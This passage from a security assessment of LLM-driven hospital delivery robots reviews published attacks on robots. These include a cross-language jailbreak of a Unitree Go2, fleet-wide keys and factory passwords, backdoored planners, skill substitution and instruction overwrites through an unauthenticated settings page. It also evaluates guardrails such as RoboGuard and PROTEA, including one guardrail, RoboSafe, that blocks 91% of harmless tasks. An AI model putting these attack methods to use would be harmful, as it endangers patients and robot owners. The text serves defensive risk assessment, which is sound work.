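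The keys are another weak point. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, cite two studies of SROS2. Deng and colleagues (2022) found weaknesses in its architecture. Sakib and colleagues (2025) stole the keystore through a supply-chain attack and showed that this could compromise control of an autonomous vehicle. An attacker with the key used to issue certificates can create new components that the robot will trust, so this key should never be stored on the robot.

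Configuration can undo the protection even if nothing is stolen. In ROS 2's permissive mode, a component that can't find its keys starts without security instead of failing. If permissions allow every component to use every topic, an attacker who takes over the least important component gains access to the wheels. The assessor should inspect the settings on the delivered robot, because a supplier may have relaxed them to make development easier.

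### Flaws in robots already on sale

Researchers have found more basic problems in commercial robots. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors*, examined the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which owners connect to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The set-up software did not properly check the network name and password it received, so someone within Bluetooth range could use those fields to run commands with full administrator rights. The software encrypted the exchange, but every unit used the same key. The flaw also affected Unitree's H1 and R1 humanoids and its four-legged Go2 and B2.

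The researchers reported their findings to Unitree before publication, but their paper describes no reply or fix. They also call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. Part of that judgement is hard to accept, because their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, while their main findings include keys shared by the whole fleet.

Three months later, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) published *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, a study of the Go2. The encryption key they found in the robot's phone app is the one the G1 researchers had published. This confirms the earlier finding, but the study doesn't establish whether Unitree had released a fix by then. A buyer should ask Unitree which software version fixes the flaw and then test that version.

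The Go2 study is particularly useful because it covers both the language model and the rest of the robot. Only one of the ten flaws it lists involves the language model.

| Flaw in the Go2 | Type | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses improper requests in English but accepts equivalents in Chinese | Language model | Insults and unsafe conversation |
| Shared key, predictable greeting and exposed Wi-Fi password during set-up (three flaws) | Ordinary software | Access to set-up and to the owner's network |
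| The app accepts any server certificate | Ordinary software | A position between the app and the cloud |
| Every robot has the same simple factory password | Ordinary software | Full control of the robot's computer |
| The app forwards commands from other apps on the phone | Ordinary software | Control of movement |
| Weak checks when an owner claims or releases the robot (two flaws) | Ordinary software | Control of the owner's account |
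| An unprotected port allows someone to copy and replace the robot's software | Ordinary hardware and software | Permanent control, after physical access |

Huang, Li and colleagues warn that the language flaw could lead to unsafe movement, but their example shows only conversation. The ordinary security flaws are more serious because an attacker who logs in with the factory password can replace the control programs and switch off safety functions, regardless of which commands the model would reject.

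In 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues disclosed 38 vulnerabilities in a Hookii robot lawnmower, a HOBOT window cleaner and a Hypershell powered exoskeleton. None of the attacks they described relied on a language model in the product.

The attackers gained control of the mower without breaking ROS 2, its middleware. A debugging service gave anyone on the local network full administrator rights without a password. The robot's files contained a login that was identical across the fleet. With this login and a default password on the maker's message server, the attackers could list 267 connected mowers and send commands to any of them.

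The window cleaner accepted Bluetooth commands from any device in range, including motor commands. The team warn that an attacker could switch off its suction while it was on a window. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, told the team it was not accepting vulnerability reports. That refusal gives a hospital good reason to choose another supplier, since later flaws may also go unrepaired.

An AI security tool did much of this work under human supervision. The paper argues that the tool found flaws that would previously have taken months of specialised research, but it estimates 33 hours for experts without the tool, compared with about seven hours with it. The researchers' company makes the tool. A roughly fivefold saving in time still matters because it lets less experienced attackers examine more products. The three machines were not delivery robots, and the results can't show how common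 such flaws are on hospital wards.

### Sensor data that leaves the building

Robots can also expose private information while working as designed. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre recorded a ten-minute session in which the G1 robot sent reports to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its user. The reports covered the battery, joints, orientation and running services.

The researchers did not confirm that audio or video left the robot. The abstract of a longer report by Mayoral-Vilches (2025), *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, lists both among the data sent to external servers, which goes further than the shorter paper's evidence. The traffic figures leave the question open. A report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes averages roughly 120 bits a second, but the shorter paper gives a rate of 1.03 million bits a second for one server. The higher rate could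 be a brief peak, or the robot could have been sending other data.

The G1's internal messages, which included audio, video and LiDAR data, were not encrypted, so anyone on the same local network could record them. The robot's chat service also connected to a remote server without checking the server's certificate, which could expose conversations to the kind of interception described in the vacuum study.

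The Hookii mower sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds and stored 456 megabytes of three-dimensional maps of the owner's property. It had its own mobile-phone connection, so blocking it on the home Wi-Fi would not have stopped all its traffic. A hospital should check its robots for such a connection before relying on its firewall.

Encryption hides the content of messages but not when the robot sends them. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ulsmaag and colleagues inferred people's activity from the unencrypted headers of a vacuum cleaner's network traffic. On a ward, the timing of messages could reveal when deliveries happen.

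The best protection is to send and store less data. At one image a second from each robot, the hospital's fleet would send the cloud the 1,152,000 images a day calculated earlier. If the robots sent an image only when the planner needed one, 600 trips with 19 calls each would produce at most 11,400 images, or about 1% as many. The robots could also crop each image to the door sign and use a delivery number in place of the patient's name. The hospital's contract should specify how long the provider keeps the data and whether it may use them for training.

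### Signatures, keys and permissions

A *digital signature* lets the robot check that a file came from the holder of a particular private key and has not changed since. A *checksum* is much weaker, because someone who alters a file can calculate a new one. The Hypershell exoskeleton protected its updates only with a checksum, and the HOBOT window cleaner accepted unsigned test data through its update service.

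The supplier should sign every file that can change the robot's behaviour, including soft prompts, standing instructions and skills. Nagaraja and colleagues describe an attack in which someone replaces a skill but keeps its trusted name, so the planner selects the right action but the robot performs a different one. The robot should also check the signatures each time it starts, since someone with access to a port like the Go2's could replace files after installation.

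A signature doesn't show that a model is harmless. If a contractor unknowingly trains a soft prompt on poisoned examples and then signs it, the signature check still passes. The hospital also needs a record of origin listing the base model, the training examples, who did the training and the hash of each resulting file. This record won't detect a backdoor either, but if someone later discovers poisoned examples, the hospital can use it to find the affected robots and ask for a clean replacement.

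Neither measure lets the hospital verify a model it can reach only through the cloud. The hospital can ask the provider for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and it can run the same set of requests each morning to see whether the model's plans have changed. This daily test should reveal an accidental change of model, but it would not detect a backdoor.

*Mutual authentication* means the robot checks the server's identity and the server checks the robot's. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend separate keys for each robot, anchored in its hardware, and fresh keys for each session. With separate keys, if an attacker steals one robot's key, the hospital can block that robot without replacing the keys on the other 19. Each command also needs a number or timestamp that the robot accepts only once. The HOBOT carried out identical commands repeatedly, so an attacker could record a valid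 command and resend it.

*Least privilege* means giving each component only the permissions it needs for its current job. Nagaraja and colleagues note that the software between the LLM and the robot may run any skill the LLM requests, even one outside the assigned task. For the nurse's delivery, that software could let the robot drive to room 12 and open the drawer only there. This limits the harm from a backdoor, an altered answer or a false notice, even if the assessor doesn't know which one caused the bad request.

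The hospital should fix the ordinary flaws first. Unique passwords, closed debugging ports and proper certificate checks are well understood, and without them an attacker can bypass most of the other protections. Least privilege should come next because it also protects against backdoors that nobody has found. The hospital can easily test most of these protections by staging a fault on a spare robot with its wheels disabled.

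| Staged fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Log in with the maker's published factory password | The login fails |
| Present a server certificate from an unknown issuer | The robot refuses the connection and enters fallback mode |
| Send a recorded command a second time | The robot rejects it |
| Use one robot's key on another robot | The server refuses the connection |
| Start a ROS 2 component without keys | The other components ignore it |
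| Change one character in a skill, soft prompt or update | The robot refuses to load the file |
| Request a valid skill that the current delivery doesn't need | The software blocks and records the request |
| Add random invented words to several hundred requests | The destination and actions stay the same |

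## Ranking threats by harm and lost service

By this stage the hospital has a long list of findings, from factory passwords to notices that divert a robot, and it can't fix them all at once. The assessor first compares the worst credible injury from each finding with a fixed limit, then ranks the findings below that limit by how much service the hospital could lose. To decide close cases, the assessor considers who can carry out the attack, how soon staff would notice it and how easily they could undo it.

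### Injury first, against a fixed limit

Lost service is a poor measure of how dangerous a threat is. Suppose a false notice causes a robot to take the tablets for room 12 to room 21, where the drawer opens for anyone and the patient swallows them. The robot finishes on time and starts its next job, so the hospital loses no robot-hours, and a ranking by uptime would put this finding last.

As a starting point, the hospital could set its limit at "negligible", the lowest grade of physical harm on CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* scale. That grade covers minor injuries at worst. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, and its scale follows IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. If a fault could credibly cause anything worse than minor injuries, the robot stays off the ward until someone repairs the fault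 or adds a protection that works independently of the model.

The word "credibly" also needs a rule, because any moving machine has some chance of hurting somebody. One option is to count an injury as credible when testers can produce the dangerous movement or delivery under safe conditions, or when the model's decisions are the only safeguard against it. The people responsible for patient safety should agree on this rule before the tests. Otherwise, people will be tempted to call an injury unlikely once they learn that the repair is expensive.

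A finding above the limit stays above it regardless of uptime. The hospital makes the repair even if it slows the robots, then looks for other ways to recover the time.

### Counting lost robot-hours

For the remaining findings, the assessor estimates the service lost in a year as

$$L = f \times d \times n,$$

where $f$ is the number of interruptions a year, $d$ the length of each in hours and $n$ the number of robots that each one stops. The table applies this to the 20-robot fleet. All its figures are illustrative, and the frequencies are guesses.

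| Incident | Robot-hours lost each time | Assumed frequency | Robot-hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage stops every robot for two hours | 40 | Twice a year | 80 |
| Repeated false alerts, unnoticed for five days | 40 | Three times a year | 120 |
| The same alerts, noticed and stopped within an hour | 0.5 | Three times a year | 1.5 |
| Bad software update grounds the fleet for three days | 960 | Once in 20 years | 48 |

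The fleet loses $2 \times 20 = 40$ robot-hours to the outage. It loses 8 robot-hours a day to the false alerts, as in the earlier example with four six-minute stops per robot, so the alerts reach the same total after five days. The alerts are easier to miss than the outage because they look like a run of minor faults.

The bad update ranks third in this list by yearly loss, but that rank depends on a guess that it happens once in 20 years. If it happened once in ten, the yearly loss would be 96 robot-hours, more than the loss from the outage. The hospital is unlikely to know which guess is right, so the assessor should try a low and a high value for each frequency. The assessor should also list the largest single loss beside the yearly one, because three days without any robots may be unacceptable however rarely it happens.

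### Reach, notice and reversal

The next table adds the facts that decide close cases, together with two findings that exceed the injury limit.

| Finding | Over the injury limit? | Who can reach it | When staff notice | How they undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking software accepts forged distance readings | Yes | Anyone on the robots' network | Perhaps only after a collision | Turn on ROS 2 authentication |
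| A notice can redirect tablets, and the drawer opens for anyone | Yes | Any visitor | When a dose goes missing | They can't, once someone has swallowed the tablets |
| Cloud outage | Depends on the cargo | The provider, or an attacker on the network | At once | Wait for the provider |
| Repeated false alerts | Depends on the cargo | Any visitor | Perhaps after days | Find and remove the loudspeaker |

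Reach already affects the frequency estimate, and notice and reversal affect duration, so multiplying the loss by extra points for these factors would count them twice. It is still useful to list them in their own columns because the assessor can check them directly, whereas the frequency is mostly a guess.

If the fleet carries linen, neither of the last two findings is likely to lead to an injury, and one incident of each causes the same loss. The false alerts should rank first because any visitor can cause them and staff may take days to notice.

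With urgent medicine the order reverses. At 600 trips in a 16-hour day, about 75 trips fall within a two-hour outage. If one trip in 25 carries urgent medicine, three patients could wait up to two hours, far beyond the hospital's 15-minute limit for a single stop. A false alert delays a trip by six minutes. Only a trip with three such stops would exceed 15 minutes, and if the 80 daily stops fell at random, that would happen to about one trip in the whole five days. (An attacker who waited outside the pharmacy could do much worse.)

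The outage then counts as an injury risk, and its 40 robot-hours no longer affect its rank. The hospital can bring the risk back below the limit without changing the robots, for example by having porters carry urgent medicine as soon as an outage begins. It should rehearse this, because the plan only works if a porter is free.

Early detection also changes the ranking. The fleet loses half a robot-hour per hour to the false alerts when they are spread over a 16-hour day. If staff notice and stop them within an hour, the outage takes 80 times as much robot time as the alerts. Noticing the outage sooner saves almost no robot time, because only the provider can end it. A cheap report that flags unusual numbers of stops could therefore help the fleet more than an expensive improvement to the model's judgement.

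### Why an attack success rate is not a probability

It is tempting to replace the guessed frequencies with published attack success rates. But the frequency of harm has two parts,

$$f = a \times q,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $q$ the chance that an attempt causes the loss on this particular ward. A success rate resembles $q$ and contains no information about $a$.

Suppose an attack works 98% of the time, takes away 40 robot-hours of service and occurs once in ten years. The average loss is about 4 robot-hours a year. The repeated false alerts could cause twice that loss in a single day, even if only one in 20 worked, because the attacker keeps trying.

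Success rates are also unreliable estimates of $q$. Studies count different things as a success, from an accepted request to a completed handover. Most results come from simulation, and Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops. These details determine how long a real robot stands still.

The error can go in either direction. For example, Steinberg and Gal's overall averages understate what a capable attacker could do because they include weak alerts that such an attacker wouldn't use.

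Broad ratings of effectiveness don't help much with ranking either. Gong and colleagues rate each attack by how well it achieved its aim in its own study. Of the 23 attacks they list against foundation models, not counting two cases of faulty training goals, they rate 20 "high". Eleven of those need white-box access, which a visitor doesn't have.

### How far each attack has got towards a real robot

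This section rates the strength of the evidence separately from the success rate, using four levels. In a *simulated decision*, a model chooses an answer or a plan and the test ends there. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the choice moves a simulated robot and changes what it sees next. A *physical robot* test happens in a laboratory or a similar setting, and a *shipped product* test attacks a machine that customers can buy. The table gives the highest level that each class of attack has reached in the studies covered so far and in one study of a social robot, discussed below.

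| Attack class | Highest level | Evidence | Main gap for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests and jailbreaks | Shipped product | RoboPAIR on a Unitree Go2 | Harm during an actual delivery |
| Misleading signs and notes | Physical robot | CHAI's printed signs and a small vehicle | Distance, angle and brief views in a corridor |
| Adversarial objects against navigation | Closed-loop simulation | AdvOF against four agents | A physical copy of the object |
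| Adversarial objects against robot arms | Physical robot | A patterned ball and two VLAs | A comparison with a plain ball |
| False safety alerts | Simulated decision | Four VLMs reading transcripts | A real loudspeaker, and the length of each stop |
| Images that freeze a model | Simulated decision | FreezeVLA on three VLAs | A printed pattern |
| Delayed answers | Mostly model and server tests | Longer answers and exhausted memory | Seconds lost by a moving robot |
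| Backdoors | Physical robot | TrojanRobot, and one demonstration of MuTRAP | How many suppliers' models contain one |
| Altered messages | Physical robot | A vacuum cleaner with an added computer | How easily an attacker reaches the connection |
| Ordinary software flaws | Shipped product | Unitree, Hookii, HOBOT and Hypershell machines | Whether the hospital's model has the same flaws |

An assessor should check such levels against the original studies. Liu and colleagues list a real robot for 16 of their 58 attack records, including the printed notes and the false alerts, but no robot moved in either of those two experiments. They list BadNAVer as simulation only, although its team also ran physical trials.

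Weak evidence changes what the hospital should do next about a finding, but doesn't lower the finding's rank. If someone has demonstrated a serious flaw on a shipped product, the hospital should repair it. If the evidence is only a simulated decision, testing one of the hospital's own robots for a day may be a better use of money than an expensive defence.

### What a severity score leaves out

Many security teams would skip most of this procedure and use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. Its main advantage is its public scoring formula, which lets a hospital compare flaws from different suppliers and write a repair deadline for each severity level into a contract.

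In version 3.1, a flaw whose effects stay within one system, and which causes some loss, scores

$$\min\big(10,\; 8.22\,VCPU + 6.42\,[1-(1-c)(1-i)(1-a)]\big),$$

rounded up to one decimal place. $V$ reflects how remote the attacker can be, $C$ how difficult the attack is, $P$ what permissions it needs, and $U$ whether another person has to do something. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, $c$, $i$ and $a$, are each 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

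The formula contains no term for duration or for the number of robots affected. For example, someone on the local network might be able to exploit two flaws easily and without a password, one that stops a single robot for six minutes and another that grounds the fleet for three days. Both flaws score 6.5 if the scorer treats each as a complete loss of availability, although the first causes 0.1 robot-hours of lost service and the second causes 960.

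Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, studied the Reachy Mini Lite, a small social robot whose settings page required no login. Eleven handwritten prompt injections failed against its cloud LLM. But both attempts to replace the LLM's standing instructions through the settings page succeeded and changed the robot's speech. One of these attempts came from another device on the network.

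This flaw scored 6.5, or "medium". The team set the availability loss to zero because they had not demonstrated any disruption. A complete loss would raise the score to 8.1, or "high". The second flaw they found let a malicious web page store new instructions on the robot's computer but not activate them. Both flaws scored 6.5, although only the first changed the robot's behaviour.

Scorers also disagree about the inputs. Akingbola and colleagues treated an attack from the same network as "adjacent". Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues found the Hookii mower's open debugging service on the local network but scored it 10.0, which the formula allows only if the attacker can be anywhere on a network. The same assumption would raise the Reachy flaw's score to 7.5.

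Scores for attacks on language models vary even less. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) cites work by Bahar and Wazan that found too little variation in the CVSS 3.1 scores assessors gave to individual LLM attacks.

CVSS's designers clarified in version 3.1 that it measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). Version 4.0 added optional information about safety and recovery, but these supplemental items do not affect the score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). A hospital can include predictable injury by adjusting the score for its own circumstances, but it has to do this itself because NIST assesses only the basic properties of each flaw in its National Vulnerability Database.

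### A scoring system made for robots

In 2018 a robot security company proposed a variant of CVSS called the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, argue that CVSS gives little weight to attacks that need physical contact because it assumes machines are in locked server rooms. Delivery robots, however, stand in public corridors. For a flaw that gives full control to anyone who touches the machine, the CVSS score is 6.8, while the RVSS score for a robot in a public area is 8.8, even before counting safety.

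RVSS also raises the score of flaws that have been public for a long time. It adds $1.2H$ to the expression in square brackets, where $H$ is 0.15 for danger to the surroundings and 0.35 for danger to people. The team compared the two systems on four flaws.

| Flaw | CVSS | RVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access control in small educational robots | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Command injection in a telepresence robot | 8.8 | 10 |
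| Memory error in an industrial arm's network service | 10 | 10 |
| ROS 2 communication software that never quits | 0 | 5.9 |

The last row is doubtful because the CVSS settings printed in the paper would give it 8.1, not 0. The row also shows why injury needs a separate limit, since other losses can outweigh safety when all are added into one score. The RVSS settings for this flaw include danger to people and no other loss, yet it scores below the flaw in educational robots, which the team thought could at worst damage the surroundings.

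RVSS also has no term for the length of an outage or the size of a fleet. In 2026, its lead author and his colleagues used CVSS 3.1 to rate 38 flaws in three consumer robots. They rated 30 of them high or critical, so the ratings don't help an owner decide which flaw to repair first.

### What scenarios add, and what they depend on

Scenario-based assessment starts with a specific event, such as a visitor playing false alerts for five days, and traces its consequences. It can take into account the cargo, the corridor and the number of robots. The three attack paths that Nagaraja and colleagues describe are scenarios of this kind.

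The weakness of this ranking is that it depends on the assessor's judgement. Another assessor might expect staff to notice an attack after an hour instead of five days, which would greatly change the ranking. The ranking also leaves out any attack that nobody thought of.

*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025) tries to show the uncertainty. Its method, RISK-MAP, combines estimates of likelihood, impact and how well defences work, and relies partly on expert judgement. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from a range. The paper applies RISK-MAP to three humanoid robots using public documents, and advises comparing final scores mainly between robots with similar capabilities.

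The hospital can do the same in a spreadsheet. If staff might take anywhere from one hour to ten working days to stop the false alerts, and every value is equally likely, the alerts cause a greater loss than one cloud outage in about half the runs. The runs show that the ranking is uncertain, but they can't correct a range that was wrong.

CVSS is better for asking a supplier to repair a known software flaw by a certain date, because both sides can check the calculation, while scenarios are better for deciding what the hospital does first. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* combines attack scenarios with CVSS, which keeps the calculation visible, but someone still has to judge which scenarios matter. For its own scenarios, the hospital can have two people independently estimate frequency and duration, then discuss the findings that their estimates rank differently.

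### What incident data exist

Records of real attacks would reduce the need for this judgement, but the research closest to field data measures exposure to attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues could reach 267 connected mowers, all possible victims. They also found that an outside client had downloaded about 725 megabytes from the maker's message server over 49 days. They don't identify the client, so it could have been an intruder or a legitimate service.

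Akingbola and colleagues examined 59 public software projects and found that 12 were genuine robot or similar applications. They could still read the code of 11, and 10 of these let anyone who could reach the program change something without logging in. These were hobby and student projects, and the team says the result doesn't measure how common the flaw is in commercial robots.

The hospital's own records, such as restart logs, repair requests and the cloud provider's outage history, can supply real values of $f$ and $d$ for accidental failures, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks. If attacks occurred at random three times a year on average, the hospital would still have about a 5% chance of a year without any, so one such year doesn't rule out a rate of nearly three. Staff may also have recorded an attack as an ordinary fault. The log should therefore allow "cause unknown"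 as an entry, and someone should check those entries for patterns, such as several stops in the same corridor at the same time of day.

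## Checking plans and limiting motion

A forged notice, a mislabelled chair and a backdoored planner affect different parts of the robot, but none causes physical harm until the robot acts on the result. Safeguards between the planner and the wheels can therefore help even if nobody knows which attack produced a bad plan. Fixed rules or a second model can check the plan before the robot sets off. While it is driving, monitors can look for problems, and a low-level controller can limit its speed and force and keep it a minimum distance from people.

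### Writing a rule that software can check

*Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about the order of events. Its most common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some point" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until" to ordinary logic. In LTL, the rule "never enter a ward without clearance" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{enter} \rightarrow \text{clear}).$$

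The formula requires the robot to have clearance at any step where it enters the ward. Software turns the formula into a small state machine and runs the planned steps through it. If a plan has the robot enter the ward and then ask for clearance, the software rejects the plan at the entry step. The same plan always gets the same result, however persuasive the request behind it was.

The formula $\neg\text{enter}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{clear}$ also makes the robot wait for clearance, but it would let the robot enter an hour after the ward had withdrawn that clearance. A rule that a robot blocking a fire exit must leave "at some point" sets no deadline, so the robot could stay there for an hour without breaking the rule. Signal temporal logic can express a limit in seconds and refer to measurements such as speed.

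*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) reviews both forms and the methods for building plans that satisfy them. It emphasises that the guarantees depend on how accurately the model represents the robot and its surroundings. In the ward example, clearance should come from the ward's own access system. If the planner can record clearance itself, a plan can pass the check and still send the robot into an isolation ward.

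Fixed rules work well for things the hospital can list, such as wards, drawers and staff permissions. *HomeGuard* (2026) argues that they work poorly in cluttered surroundings, where descriptions are unreliable and objects can interact in too many ways for people to write a rule for each. This is a bigger problem for a household robot in a kitchen than for a delivery robot with a dozen skills.

### RoboGuard writes rules for the current map

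RoboGuard uses an LLM to adapt general rules to the robot's surroundings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) give this LLM three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The LLM also receives the robot's current map and a list of its skills. It then writes LTL rules about particular places, such as $\mathbf{G}(\neg\text{goto(region\_1)})$, which forbids the robot to go to region 1.

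Ordinary software combines these rules and releases the proposed plan only if the plan breaks none of them. The LLM that writes the rules never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request can't influence it directly.

The team tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. They used ten wordings of each on three types of simulated map. RoboPAIR's automated jailbreaks succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's rules and adapt to them, the rate was 5.2%, which is above the paper's headline figure of "under 2.5%".

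In tests of 35 harmful requests on a physical wheeled robot, the jailbreaks always worked without RoboGuard and never worked with it. With so few requests, the true success rate against RoboGuard could plausibly be as high as 8%. RoboGuard also let the robot complete all ten harmless tasks, but ten are too few to rule out a 20% false-alarm rate.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the software always enforces the rules it receives, but not that those rules are the right ones. They attribute RoboGuard's failures to missing or incorrect rules. For example, RoboGuard's LLM sometimes has to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the team removed the LLM's step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. This LLM, like the planner, therefore needs retesting after every change.

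*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) criticises RoboGuard for filtering plans before execution without managing recovery afterwards. The point about recovery is fair, but RoboGuard does keep checking during a trip. In one physical trial, it allowed the robot to explore an apparently empty area, then added a rule when a person appeared on the map.

### PROTEA and the medicine in the box

A plan can be harmful even if every step looks reasonable on its own. Suppose a robot puts a medicine container in a box, does something else and then throws the box away. The last step looks harmless to a checker that has no record of what is in the box.

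PROTEA keeps such a record. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, developed it at Binghamton University. According to Popular Science, the team presented it at IROS 2026 together with MuTRAP, the planner backdoor described earlier. PROTEA works as follows:

1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't use from the description of the surroundings.
2. An LLM judges the next step, using the current state of the remaining objects and the steps so far.
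3. If the LLM finds the step harmless, a second call to an LLM works out the new state, such as "the medicine is in the box", and the software stores it.
4. The process repeats until the plan ends or the judge calls a step malicious.

To test it, the team took 750 ordinary household plans from the VirtualHome simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. The harmful steps stayed together in easy cases, were separated by two to four harmless steps in medium cases, and by at least five in hard cases. The project's web page, *PROTEA*, gives a total of 1,438 plans.

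The paper reports recall (malicious plans detected) and precision (alarms that were genuine) but no false-alarm rates, which have to be estimated. If $R$ is recall, $P$ precision, $M$ the number of malicious plans and $B$ the number of harmless ones, the false-alarm rate is

$$f = \frac{RM}{B}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same model reads the entire plan and description once. The 750 original plans are assumed to be the harmless ones and the other 688 to be malicious.

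| Judge | One reading: detection, estimated false alarms | PROTEA: detection, estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0%, 9% | 92.4%, 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5%, 3% | 85.6%, 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5%, 7% | 94.6%, 39% |

With these three models, PROTEA raised far more false alarms and detected no more attacks overall. Altaweel and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, such as treating a robot's approach to a bin as malicious before the robot has thrown anything away. Judging each step separately also gives the model more chances to be wrong.

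PROTEA helped three weaker judges more. In a single reading, Llama 3.3 detected 78.7% of malicious plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects improved detection, and tracking each step improved it further. The gain was especially clear for plans that discarded important items, the category closest to a hospital losing a patient's tablets.

The paper recommends either method for models like the first three, but the single reading performed better in its results. PROTEA is also slow because it normally makes two model calls per step. On 18 sample plans, it averaged about 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini.

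Shiqi Zhang, one of the developers, described PROTEA to Popular Science as "reasonably accurate". That is a fair description of how well the stronger models detect malicious plans, but it is generous given the false alarms. The 1,438 plans are also less varied than their number suggests, because the malicious ones reuse the same 91 behaviours. The medicine example comes from a physical demonstration in which the robot carried out the malicious plan and threw the medicine away. The demonstration showed that a robot could execute the plan, but did not show PROTEA preventing it.

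### Comparing guardrails on the same tasks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six protections on the same simulated household robot. The tests used 300 harmful requests, altered by five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 harmless ones. The table shows four of the protections with GPT-4o as the planner. RoboSafe and EMBGuard date from 2026.

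| Protection | What it checks | Attacks causing harm | Harmless tasks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Added computing time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% | – |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% | Almost none |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan's text, using a trained model | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | The plan's text, using a trained model | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% | Under 1 s |
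| RoboSafe | Each action, using rules that an LLM writes | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe intervened in about 93% of attacks and 91% of harmless tasks, so it barely distinguished between them. Its tendency to block almost everything is enough to explain the low harm rate that makes it look like the strongest defence. Stopping 91% of all tasks at random would have reduced harm to about 4%, slightly better than RoboSafe's result. Wang and colleagues instead credit the low rate to checking actions just before execution. This is one team's test, and different settings might give a better balance between preventing harm and allowing harmless tasks.

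RoboGuard also did much worse on these household tasks than in its own paper. With RoboGuard in place, attacks caused harm in 23.9% of trials, and its checks took 7.6 seconds per task. The household tasks involved hazards such as fire and poisoning, whereas the RoboGuard paper tested a robot that mainly drove around and inspected things.

Part of RoboGuard's apparent benefit is unexplained. It intervened in 18% of attacks, so it could have reduced harm by at most 18 percentage points, but the measured drop was 24 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that replanning made the difference, but replanning would itself be an intervention. Variation between runs may explain some of the drop.

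Llama Guard balanced preventing harm and allowing harmless tasks better when it checked the text of the request before planning. Harm fell to 20.1%, and Llama Guard blocked only 2.7% of harmless tasks. However, the comparison favours this approach because all five attacks changed the request. A request check can't detect a false notice that the robot reads later.

### Why most alarms would be false

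A plan checker on a hospital ward will mostly see harmless plans. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is malicious, and a checker detects 95% of malicious plans and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If $r$ is the share of malicious plans, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{dr}{dr + f(1-r)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.999} \approx 4.5\%.$$

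If the fleet produces 1,000 plans a day, including changes of plan during its 600 trips, the checker blocks about 20 harmless plans. At six minutes each, these blocks use 120 of the 192 minutes that the hospital allows for all interruptions. Staff would see about 21 alarms a day, about 20 of them false, and would probably soon start approving blocked plans without looking closely.

Precision figures from a test set can therefore be very misleading. GPT-OSS-120B had a precision of 96.3% in a single reading of a test set in which about half the plans were malicious. If only one plan in 1,000 were malicious, its precision would fall to just under 3% at the estimated false-alarm rate of 3%.

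Checking every step makes it more likely that a harmless task will be wrongly interrupted. Kim and colleagues describe a medicine delivery that needed 19 tool calls. If a checker wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 32% of such deliveries.

The hospital can avoid most of these blocks by not sending routine plans to the LLM judge. Engineers can approve a standard delivery plan in advance, leaving only the room and patient to fill in. Ordinary software then checks the robot's clearance and applies the destination and drawer rules described earlier. If 950 of the 1,000 daily plans follow this pattern, the LLM judge checks only 50 and wrongly blocks about one a day.

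This arrangement also reduces delay. RoboGuard takes 7.6 seconds and PROTEA takes 25, both longer than the hospital's illustrative three-second response target, but fixed rules take almost no time. The robot can wait at its dock while the judge checks the few unusual plans.

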